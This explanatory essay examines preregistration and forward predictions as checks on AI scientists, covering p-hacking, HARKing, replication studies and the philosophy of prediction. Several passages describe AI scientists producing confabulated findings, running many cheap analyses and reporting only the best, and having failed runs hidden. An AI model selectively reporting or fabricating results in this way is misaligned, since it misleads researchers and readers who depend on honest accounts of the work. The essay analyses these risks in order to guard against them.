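# Preregistered forward predictions as a check on AI-accelerated science

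## What is a preregistered forward prediction, and what is it meant to prevent?

A preregistered forward prediction is a public, dated statement, made before the data exist, of what they will show. It must be precise enough that anyone can later judge whether it was right. "At least 60% of the patients who enrol next year will improve within six weeks" could qualify, but "The treatment looks promising" is too vague. The practice grows out of preregistration, in which researchers file a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they see the data. Medicine and then psychology adopted preregistration to guard against false findings, meaning reported effects or relations that do not exist or that run in the opposite direction.

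Preregistered forward predictions have a new use in checking the work of AI scientists, which are systems of language models and tools that carry out several or all steps of a research project. These systems can propose hypotheses, analyse data and write papers faster than anyone can check the results, and some of those results are false. Most of the ways research produces false findings are older than AI, though, and are easiest to understand in research that people did themselves.

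### What a significance test measures

Suppose a woman says she can foresee coin tosses. She calls 20 tosses and gets 15 right. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that she is guessing and each call has an even chance of being right. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Here it is the chance that a guesser would get at least 15 of 20 right, about 0.02. Researchers usually set a significance threshold of 0.05 and call any result at or below it statistically significant. Her result is significant by that standard, but 14 correct calls, with a p-value of 0.058, would not have been.

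A p-value of 0.02 is calculated by assuming that she is guessing, so it cannot also be the probability that she is guessing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put this error first in a list of 25 common misreadings. They add that a p-value is valid only if nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. If she were purely guessing through 20 sessions of 20 tosses, she would have about a 34% chance of making 15 or more correct calls in at least one session. If she then reported only her best session, its p-value would still be 0.02 or lower.

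Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. If the woman could call 70% of tosses correctly, a 20-toss test would give a significant result only about 42% of the time, while a 100-toss test would do so more than 99% of the time. Failing the short test is therefore weak evidence against her.

The natural remedy for a lucky session is replication, which means testing the same question on new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes replication from reproducibility, which means rerunning the same analysis on the same data. Rerunning the arithmetic on the woman's 15 correct calls would reproduce her result but would not show whether she was lucky.

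### How false findings get into print

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. For more than a decade, Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University produced popular results about eating, including the claim that larger plates make people overeat. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts that investigators found the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Eighteen papers were retracted, and Wansink resigned.

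In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much a few ordinary research choices can raise the false-positive rate, even without bad intent. They simulated 15,000 random samples that contained no effect, with 20 observations in each of two groups. They analysed each sample in several ways, as a flexible researcher might, and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below the significance threshold.

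| What the researcher leaves open | False positives at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender, or test for a gender difference in the effect | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

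With all four choices open, a researcher testing for an effect that doesn't exist is more likely than not to get a false positive. Even at a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the combined rate was 21.5%. Such practices are not unusual, and Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. In another simulation, a researcher who began with 10 observations per group and retested after each new one, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time.

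They also did this with real people. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The participants, data and statistical test were all real, but the conclusion that the song made people younger is impossible.

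Analysts with no stake in the answer also get different results from the same data. In one part of SCORE, a large US-funded programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought best. The Center for Open Science reports that only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, although 74% reached the same conclusion. Researchers therefore usually have some choice in how they analyse their data, and one who wants a particular answer can take advantage of it.

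HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is a different fault. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been formed before. Suppose the coin-caller does no better than chance overall but happens to do well on Thursdays. It would be HARKing to write a paper that opens with a theory of why foresight should peak on Thursdays and then reports that the data confirm it. The arithmetic may be correct, but the reader cannot tell that the theory was based on the same data used to confirm it.

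Selective publication filters out whole studies. Authors submit, and journals accept, positive results more readily than null ones, so failures go unpublished and the literature overstates what works. The filter seems strong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) estimated that about 90% of 3,066 claims in a sample of 200 papers from these fields had significant results.

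That figure comes from SCORE's replication study, published in April 2026 and among the largest checks so far on how these practices affect a literature. SCORE also tried to forecast which findings would replicate. Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Counting by paper, 49% replicated, meaning they gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. About 10% gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no clear effect. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies (accounting for about 6% of the variation in an outcome) to 0.10 in the replications (about 1%).

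Low power does not explain much of this, since the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But a failed replication does not prove the original false. Tyner and colleagues picked only positive results, which chance inflates slightly on average, so the replications were bound to find somewhat smaller effects. The success rate also ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 ways of judging a replication. The original papers date from 2009 to 2018, before many journals tightened their rules, so newer work may do better.

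An AI system can commit every one of these faults, and its fluent writing can make them harder to notice. A confabulated finding is a false finding that an AI system fluently presents as supported, whether through invention, error or selective analysis. *When AI Does Science* (2025), which tested the AI scientist KOSMOS on problems in radiation biology, warns that language models can produce many hypotheses in convincing language and that readers may mistake the fluency for thought. Readers can no longer rely on clumsy writing as a rough warning sign of careless work.

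### Where registration came from

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s to find patients for trials. They didn't begin building registries to deal with unpublished null results until the mid-1980s, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019). In the United States, a 1997 law required the National Institutes of Health to create a public register of trials of experimental drugs for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, according to the site's timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*.

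Pressure from journals changed behaviour. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made trial registration a condition of publication. In the months before the September deadline, the number of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *publish or perish*. A 2007 law then extended the duty to register to more kinds of trial, required summary results, and set fines of up to $10,000 a day.

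Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic abilities, developed a stronger version decades before mainstream psychologists did. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor at Utrecht, proposed that experimenters write their paper before running the study, leaving only the results and their interpretation blank, and begin the study once an editor had promised to publish the paper whatever the results. The journal that Johnson founded with Sybo Schouten adopted this policy in 1976 and published such papers until about 1993. Wiseman and colleagues regard the policy as a prototype of the registered report, with a single round of review and none of the later safeguards.

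Parapsychology also alerted psychologists to problems with their own methods. In 2011 Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show people sensing the future. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, preregistered three attempts to repeat one of them, in which an exercise done after a memory test was supposed to improve performance on the test. With 150 participants in total, they found no evidence of the effect (combined p = 0.83). According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, Bem's results were uncomfortable because his methods closely resembled those of ordinary psychology. If those methods could produce evidence for precognition, they could also produce evidence for many other effects that don't exist. Some of the first preregistered psychology studies appeared on the Open Science Framework, a public research platform,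 in 2012, and in 2013 *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept registered reports.

Registration is now routine in some fields. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts more than half a million entries on ClinicalTrials.gov and over 100,000 public registrations on the Open Science Framework. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that publication venues for AI research, by contrast, did not require researchers to preregister experiments.

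### Four commitments that people confuse

The word "preregistered" covers several commitments, and a study can make one without the others. For example, Maziarz points out in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that researchers could at first register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov without giving a primary outcome measure or an analysis plan. Such an entry made the trial's existence public, which helps prevent selective publication but does almost nothing to prevent p-hacking.

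For example, an AI scientist might search hospital records and hypothesize that a common blood-pressure drug delays dementia.

Registering an analysis plan would mean specifying in advance which patients to include, how long to follow them, what to adjust for and which test to run. This would remove the choices that Simmons and colleagues exploited, but it would not require anyone to predict the result. The hospital records may also already be on the server, in which case outsiders have to trust that neither the researchers nor the model accessed them before the plan was filed.

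Registering a hypothesis would mean recording a claim such as "this drug delays dementia" before the test. This makes it hard for researchers to pretend afterwards that they had expected a different result, which is known as HARKing. But the claim doesn't specify the group of patients, the size of the effect or the date, so whoever runs the analysis can still search for a version of the data in which the drug looks good.

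In a registered report, a journal's referees review the plan before the results exist. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the results whether or not they support the prediction. This removes most of the reason to leave a null result unpublished, and it lets referees fix a poor design while it can still be changed.

A forward prediction would be that, among patients over 65 who start the drug in 2027, the hospital's records will show between 10% and 30% fewer new dementia diagnoses by the end of 2030 than among similar patients who start a named alternative. No one can have adjusted this prediction to fit the results, because the patients have not yet taken the drug.

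Thomas and colleagues argue that preregistration's protection has always depended on the data not existing when the researcher makes the commitment. This hardly needed stating for traditional laboratory experiments, because the participants had not yet taken part. Researchers do need to make it explicit when they work with an archive, or with a language model that anyone can query again at any time.

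Their own study shows how to restore the condition. Researchers now use language models to label data, and a researcher who dislikes the labels can reword the prompt until they support the desired conclusion. Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate what share of a set of peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written; since the reviews predate public chatbots, the true share should be zero. On 25 March 2026 they registered 11 configurations of prompt and settings, the cut-offs for calling a result false, and a rule for choosing a model that no company had yet released. The first to qualify was Grok 4.20. Seven of the configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of those did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Seven is a small number, but nobody could have tested the configurations on Grok 4.20 before they were registered.

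Outsiders must be able to check when a prediction was recorded. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), an evaluation of language models, separated its ten hypotheses from its eleven forward predictions. Its researchers recorded the predictions before collecting any data on the models concerned, but they kept the records in their own version-control system and concede that no outsider can audit the timestamps. Readers therefore have to take the researchers' word for the dates, which registration is meant to make unnecessary.

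### The proposal for AI

Time, money and patience limit how many analyses human researchers can try. Vaccaro observes that an extra run of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, and that abandoned runs usually don't appear in the published paper. As a demonstration, Vaccaro used 2,430 specifications to test language models for anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to drift towards a number seen beforehand. A paper could have found strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect, depending on which specifications it reported.

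Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Human teams outside medicine have resisted preregistration partly because it is extra work. For an AI system, it is just one more automated call in the pipeline, so Bisht and colleagues argue that skipping it would be deliberate. They admit that it would be difficult to get the field to agree on a central repository and comply with it.

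Under their proposal, a registered hypothesis can still be as loose as "this drug delays dementia". The stricter requirement is that each AI-generated hypothesis carry a forward prediction: a public, timestamped statement about data that do not yet exist, which someone later scores against those data. Filing the prediction would add almost no work to registration, but waiting for the data would add delay. Bisht and colleagues note that a single attempt to synthesise a new material can take months. The dementia prediction above could not be settled before the end of 2030.

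## Why should a prediction count for more than an explanation found afterwards?

The AI scientist in the dementia example would already have years of hospital records that fit its hypothesis. Waiting until 2030 for new records is worthwhile only if a successful prediction is better evidence than an equally good fit to old data. Philosophers say a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and they have argued for nearly two centuries about whether accommodated data are weaker evidence than predicted data.

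In the 1840s William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck and must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and tried to explain why people give predictions more weight. He thought the extra support comes from the other reasons people usually have for believing a hypothesis they propose before seeing the data, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made first.

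### Risky predictions and novel facts

Karl Popper thought that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could adjust their explanations to fit anything that happened, but that Einstein's theory of relativity predicted specific observations that might have turned out otherwise. He concluded that a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one that people unaware of the theory would have expected to fail. He thought scientists could tentatively keep a theory that passed such a test until it failed a later one, but that passing did not make the theory probable.

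Popper also gave a formula for the severity of a test, set out in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025). It divides the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. Suppose doctors who have never heard of the dementia hypothesis see a 50% chance that patients on the drug will have fewer new diagnoses, and a 15% chance that they will have 10% to 30% fewer. If the hypothesis raises those chances to 95% and 75%, the loose prediction scores 1.9 and the narrow one scores 5.

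Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. When an observation conflicts with a programme's core ideas, scientists protect those ideas by adjusting secondary assumptions. Lakatos accepted this as long as each adjustment also predicted some new fact, and he judged programmes over the long run by whether those predictions came true.

For Popper and Lakatos, a fact was novel if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. But astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it, and physicists still regarded it as strong evidence for general relativity. Elie Zahar, and John Worrall in papers of 1978 and 1985, therefore asked instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that it is fairly easy to establish when someone observed a fact, but much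 harder to establish whether a theorist used it.

### Does timing itself add support?

On the strong view, a prediction is better evidence simply because it was made in advance. Ronald Giere took an extreme version of this view in 1984, arguing that data used to build a hypothesis give it no support because they could not have refuted it.

Few philosophers now agree with Giere that results used to build a hypothesis cannot support it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the counterexample of a teacher who calculates a class's average test score. Her claim about the average is built entirely from the scores, yet the scores are conclusive evidence for it. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) describes an imagined case in which a hypothesis has predicted a long run of results and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more. On Giere's view,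 the modified hypothesis would have no support, while the original, which doesn't fit the new result, would keep all of its support.

Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, takes another difficulty from Alan Musgrave. Suppose two scientists, Ann and Ben, arrive at the same theory. Ann builds it from two sets of data, while Ben builds it from one set and predicts the other. If prediction mattered in itself, the same data would support the theory when Ben proposed it but not when Ann did.

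On the weak view, timing matters because if the hypothesis came before the data, we know that the data did not shape it. Defenders of this view disagree about why that is worth knowing.

Worrall's answer is that data used to set a value a theory leaves open typically give no support to the theory itself. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the calculated wavelength only for someone who already has grounds to accept the wave theory. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the new pattern supports both the wavelength and the theory. The dementia hypothesis also has open values, such as the age cut-off, the follow-up period and the comparison drug.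 If an AI scientist set them by finding what made the drug look best in the old records, the good fit is little evidence that the drug works.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues that successful prediction shows that a method is reliable. If someone watches 99 tosses of a coin, reads back the results and adds that the 100th will be heads, we would give that prediction about an even chance. If someone instead writes down 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right, we would be nearly certain about the 100th. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in 600 billion billion billion, so even someone who thought only one forecaster in a trillion had a reliable method should conclude that this one did.

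Maher finds the same reasoning in the reception of Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table. In 1871 the table held 62 elements, and Mendeleyev described in detail three more that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical until the discovery of gallium and then scandium, after which they expected to find the third. These discoveries raised the number of elements supporting the table only from 62 to 64, so Maher attributes the chemists' change of mind to the successful predictions. However, Douglas and Magnus note that scholars still dispute how much the predictions impressed chemists, and that some of Mendeleyev's other predictions were wrong.

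The wrong predictions matter because reliability is a success rate. Choi points out that a bad method can look good if its failures are missing from the record. Eric Barnes made a similar objection to the coin example. He imagined a large community of forecasters, in which the one with a perfect record seems lucky, like a lottery winner. If 1,024 people each guess ten tosses, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right.

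Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, replies that Maher has not shown that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way. Maher's argument is also limited, because another successful prediction adds nothing by this route if we already know how reliable a method is.

Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, which means matching the data so closely that the theory captures their random errors as well as the underlying pattern. A curve with enough bends can pass through almost any set of points, but it will usually predict the next point badly. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this. In the form Hitchcock and Sober use, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability of the data under its best-fitting version, minus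 the number of adjustable values. A model with three adjustable values and a log probability of −50 scores −53. A model with ten fits better, at −46, but scores −56, so we should expect it to predict less well.

Hitchcock and Sober compare Annie, who sees all the data before proposing a theory, with Penny, who sees some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. If they propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare their theories' scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. But if we don't know what the theories are or how Annie and Penny arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

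Readers may not be able to calculate the score even for a published theory. Douglas and Magnus observe that someone can take a curve with many adjustable values, fix all but one, and present it as a curve with only one. A reader who doesn't know that the author fixed the others by looking at the data will subtract far too little.

### One planned test and the best of twenty

Hidden choices weaken an ordinary significance test in the same way, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose a researcher plans one analysis, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. A real effect will give a significant result 80% of the time, and pure noise will give one 5% of the time. A significant result is therefore 16 times more probable if the effect is real than if it is not, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

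Now suppose the researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports only the best. If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the researcher will have something to report 64% of the time. If the effect is real and each analysis has an 80% chance of detecting it, at least one will almost certainly do so. A positive result is now about 1.6 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't (100% versus 64%).

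The difference is large in practice. The last row of the table assumes that one in ten of the hypotheses tested is true.

| | One planned analysis | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant result if the effect is real | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Significant result if there is no effect | 5% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Share of significant results that are true | 64% | 15% |

Analyses of a single data set usually overlap, so 20 of them would produce at least one false positive less often than 20 independent analyses would. But the four ordinary choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated together produced false positives almost as often as 20 independent analyses would.

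A reader who knows about all 20 analyses can correct for them by requiring a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), which brings the chance of a false success back to about 5%. A reader who sees only the best result can't know that a correction is needed.

Some statisticians deny that the researcher's plans should affect how we read the data. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. A researcher who kept collecting data until the results looked good would then have the same evidence as one who fixed the sample size beforehand and got identical data. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, objects that even if the assessment of the evidence stays the same, the chance of reaching it wrongly grows.

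This dispute matters less when a researcher conceals most of the results. A reader who has all 20 analyses can weigh them together, whatever the plan was, but a reader who has only the best one must consider how likely the researcher was to get such a result to report, which depends on the number of attempts.

### Severe tests

Mayo's theory of severe testing explains when searching through many results weakens the evidence. A test is severe if a false claim would very probably fail it. Reporting the best of 20 analyses is not a severe test, since noise would pass it 64% of the time. Mayo's example of a search that doesn't weaken the evidence is checking a DNA database for someone who matches a sample from a crime. If the database holds a million people and the test wrongly matches one person in a trillion, the chance of any false match is one in a million. A match is then strong evidence,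 even though the police had no suspect in mind. If the test wrongly matched one person in a thousand, the same search would implicate about 1,000 innocent people.

Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, uses Mayo's theory of severe testing to justify preregistration. Researchers with perfect memory could avoid bias by making a mental note of their plans, but writing the plans down lets other people judge how easily the claim could have failed. Registration does not make a test severe by itself, and an unregistered test can be severe if there was only one way to analyse the data. Lakens therefore wants researchers to register which results would count against their claim, as well as which analysis they will run. A narrow prediction also makes a test more severe, because fewer results would fit it.

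Lakens illustrates this with researchers who register a prediction that two quantities have a straight-line relationship. They don't find one, but a curve fits well. A reviewer who has seen similar curves in unpublished data finds this convincing. Then the reviewer gets the raw data and finds that the researchers broke their rule for when to stop collecting data, and that they calculated the outcome in eight ways, only one of which gives a significant curve. The reviewer now doubts that they tested the claim severely, even though the curve fits as well as before.

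### Could better theory or more openness do the same job?

Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that the credibility of a result depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on the correct use of significance tests. According to Maziarz, they concluded that researchers should work on making better predictions and choosing better experiments. The history of Bode's law, a formula for the spacing of the planets, gives their argument some support. The formula correctly predicted the distance to Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but nobody had a theory of why it should hold. Astronomers later discovered Neptune far from where the formula placed it.

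The arithmetic also supports part of their case. If only one in a thousand hypotheses is true, fewer than 2% of significant results will be true findings, even when every researcher runs a single planned test. An AI system that produces hypotheses with little effort and without good reasons could easily produce true ones this rarely, and registration cannot fix that.

But better theory doesn't remove the need to know how someone tested it. A theory can settle what to predict and still leave many ways to analyse the data, so *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* treats registering a prediction and registering an analysis plan as separate tasks. Lakens accepts that registration would be unnecessary if theory left only one possible analysis, but the claim that a blood-pressure drug delays dementia leaves many.

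In a 2020 paper that Maziarz summarises, Rubin objected that readers don't need to know whether a researcher made each decision before or after seeing the data, provided that the researcher can demonstrate integrity in other ways, such as through openness. Lakens (2024) partly agrees, and lists open lab notebooks, sensitivity analyses and robustness checks as other ways to argue that a test was severe. If a result holds under every reasonable analysis, for example, it hardly matters which one the researcher tried first. These methods suit exploratory work, where a fixed plan may make little sense.

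In the 2025 paper, Rubin adds that preregistration does not help judge severity in Popper's sense. Popper's formula contains only the hypothesis, the evidence and background knowledge, so the researcher's reasons for choosing them are irrelevant. Popper relied on other scientists to expose a biased colleague's mistakes. That defence works only if critics can keep up with the research, which is doubtful when AI scientists produce it.

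Rubin also argues that registration does not clarify severity in Mayo's sense if researchers may depart from their plans, because nobody can then say how often the whole procedure would produce a false positive. This is a good objection to registration that allows such departures. Rubin describes one remedy, which is to register code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically.

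Dellsén argues that someone who has predicted a result has a motive to fabricate or alter data to match it, while someone who has not yet formed a hypothesis can fit one to the data. In surveys that Dellsén cites, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. Dellsén thinks that prediction and accommodation usually each have some advantage, and that there is no obvious way to tell which is greater. In the dementia example, the risk of fabrication would be small if hospital staff recorded the diagnoses without knowing about the prediction. It would be larger if an AI scientist collected the data in its own automated laboratory.

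### When nobody can observe the search

Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it and then publicly predicts the same evidence. If we could watch everything in the laboratory, we could ignore the announcement, because we would know how many analyses the scientist had tried and which values came from the data, and could judge the theory accordingly.

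Outsiders usually see only an AI scientist's finished paper. They don't know how many analyses the AI ran, or whether its language model had already learned about relevant results in training. Hitchcock and Sober think successful prediction is informative in this situation, and it is also where Mayo's standard is hardest to apply to old data. The case for forward predictions by AI therefore needs only the weak view.

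Rubin's alternative would work if outsiders could inspect a complete log of the search. A computer can record its steps more thoroughly than a person with a notebook, but its operator can hide failed runs by deleting them or using another machine. A complete log matters less when a prediction is tested on data that do not yet exist. If a false prediction has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, searching old records cannot raise that chance.

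But the operator can still register many predictions and publicise only the successes. Twenty independent predictions from false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, the same as 20 analyses of noise. Readers who cannot observe the operator need to see every registered prediction to judge any one success.

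## Did preregistration reduce false findings?

Researchers have now registered enough studies to check whether registration reduces false findings in practice, as it should given the arithmetic of planned and unplanned tests. Some checks compare the results of registered and unregistered studies, and others compare registered plans with the published results. The findings are less encouraging than advocates of registration expected. Registering a study seems to change little by itself, and researchers often depart from their plans without telling readers. Positive results dropped most in heart trials and parapsychology, but registration may not fully explain the drops even there.

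### What a count of positive results can tell us

Nobody can count false findings directly without knowing which hypotheses are true, so most studies of registration count positive results instead. If researchers who don't register get positive results by p-hacking and HARKing, those who do register should report fewer of them. That expectation is reasonable, but the count can overstate or understate the reduction in false findings.

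Suppose a field tests 200 hypotheses. In the first row of the table, researchers don't preregister, detect 60% of real effects, and p-hack enough to get a positive result from 30% of false hypotheses. The other rows show two things that might happen once they preregister.

| | True hypotheses | Real effects found | False positives | All positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
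| Unregistered, with p-hacking | 100 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 67% |
| Registered, larger samples, no p-hacking | 100 | 85 | 5 | 90 | 94% |
| Registered, riskier hypotheses, p-hacking as before | 40 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 33% |

The last column shows the positive predictive value, the share of reported positive findings that are true, which registration is supposed to raise. In the second row it rises a lot, but the number of positive results stays at 90 because the larger samples detect 25 more real effects while false positives fall by 25. In the third row there are fewer positive results, but a smaller share of them are true.

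Replicating a sample of registered findings and a similar sample of unregistered ones would be a more direct test, but it would cost far more than counting.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure meant to settle whether the treatment worked. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had.

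Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials could have claimed success, and the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one. Some researchers before 2000 did have that freedom, since 7 of the 30 earlier papers never specified a primary outcome.

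Some rival explanations fit the data poorly. The later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with an effective alternative, which is harder to beat than a placebo. Of the later trials, 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Researchers had not run out of promising drugs either, because nearly all the later trials tested treatments that regulators had already approved. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary cardiac care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. NHLBI had also become more involved in running the trials, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones.

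Because every later trial registered and no earlier trial did, we can't use the data to separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin accept this and make no causal claim. Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list had begun to receive funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have registered partway through. Registering at that stage can still stop researchers from choosing an outcome after they know the results, but it can't have shaped the trial from the start.

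Wiseman and Watt summarise three broader comparisons in medicine, which disagree. Odutayo and colleagues (2017) found no difference between the outcomes of registered and unregistered trials. Dechartres and colleagues (2016) found larger effects in unregistered trials, as did Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018) in orthodontics. Researchers running unregistered trials could have exaggerated their effects, but the difference could also arise if those trials were smaller or less careful in other ways.

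### Registration with and without a plan

Economists who register a trial with the American Economic Association provide basic facts about it. A detailed analysis plan is optional, and about half of them attach one. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore examine registration and planning separately in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

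Brodeur and colleagues examined results near the significance threshold rather than counting all positive results. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an estimated effect 1.96 times as large as its standard error. If researchers report whatever they find, results just above 1.96 should be about as common as results just below it. An excess just above 1.96 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, or that journals rejected results that just missed it.

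Registration made no detectable difference. Near the significance threshold, results from registered trials were about 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered trials, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.449). A second method estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered trials.

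Filing a plan seemed to matter more than registration alone. Among registered trials, results near the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the researchers had filed a plan. The publication ratio was 1.38 for trials with a plan and 2.09 for trials without one.

This result, which people often cite as evidence that detailed plans work, is weaker than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison and describe it as exploratory. The difference between trials registered with and without a plan appeared at the 0.05 threshold but not at 0.10. A more serious problem is that trials with a plan did no better than unregistered trials, as they should have if plans reduce p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers who register may differ from those who don't. For example, economists who register without a plan may do so only to satisfy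 a journal, and may be a little less careful than average.

Gaps in the registrations help explain why registration alone achieved so little. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Some registrations described their outcomes so loosely that almost anything would fit, such as "health outcomes" instead of "cardiac arrest". The definition of preregistration also included any trial registered before its end date. Only 29 articles described trials that had registered before they started, and those too showed a bump in results just past the threshold.

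The study's tests detect only p-hacking that pushes a result just past the significance threshold, so they would miss a researcher who searched until reaching p = 0.001. Randomised trials in economics also show less p-hacking than other economic research, so registration has less of it to reduce. But the null result has some support from an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, which compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals required registration and found no change near the threshold.

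### Matched studies in psychology

Psychology ought to be a fairer test, because psychologists who preregister a study are normally expected to include an analysis plan. According to Wiseman and Watt, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of others, and Toth and colleagues (2021) found them in 48% and 66% respectively. Both comparisons counted registered reports among the preregistered studies, so the lower rates could have come from the journals' promise to publish whatever the results, rather than from preregistration itself.

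Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues excluded registered reports from *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* to isolate the effect of preregistration. They matched each of 193 studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with an unregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same papers. On average, 69% of the results in the registered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the unregistered ones. Effects were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

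The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Their researchers were also more likely to have calculated how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). Larger samples help because small studies miss true effects and exaggerate the ones they find, but registration was mainly supposed to bring a different improvement.

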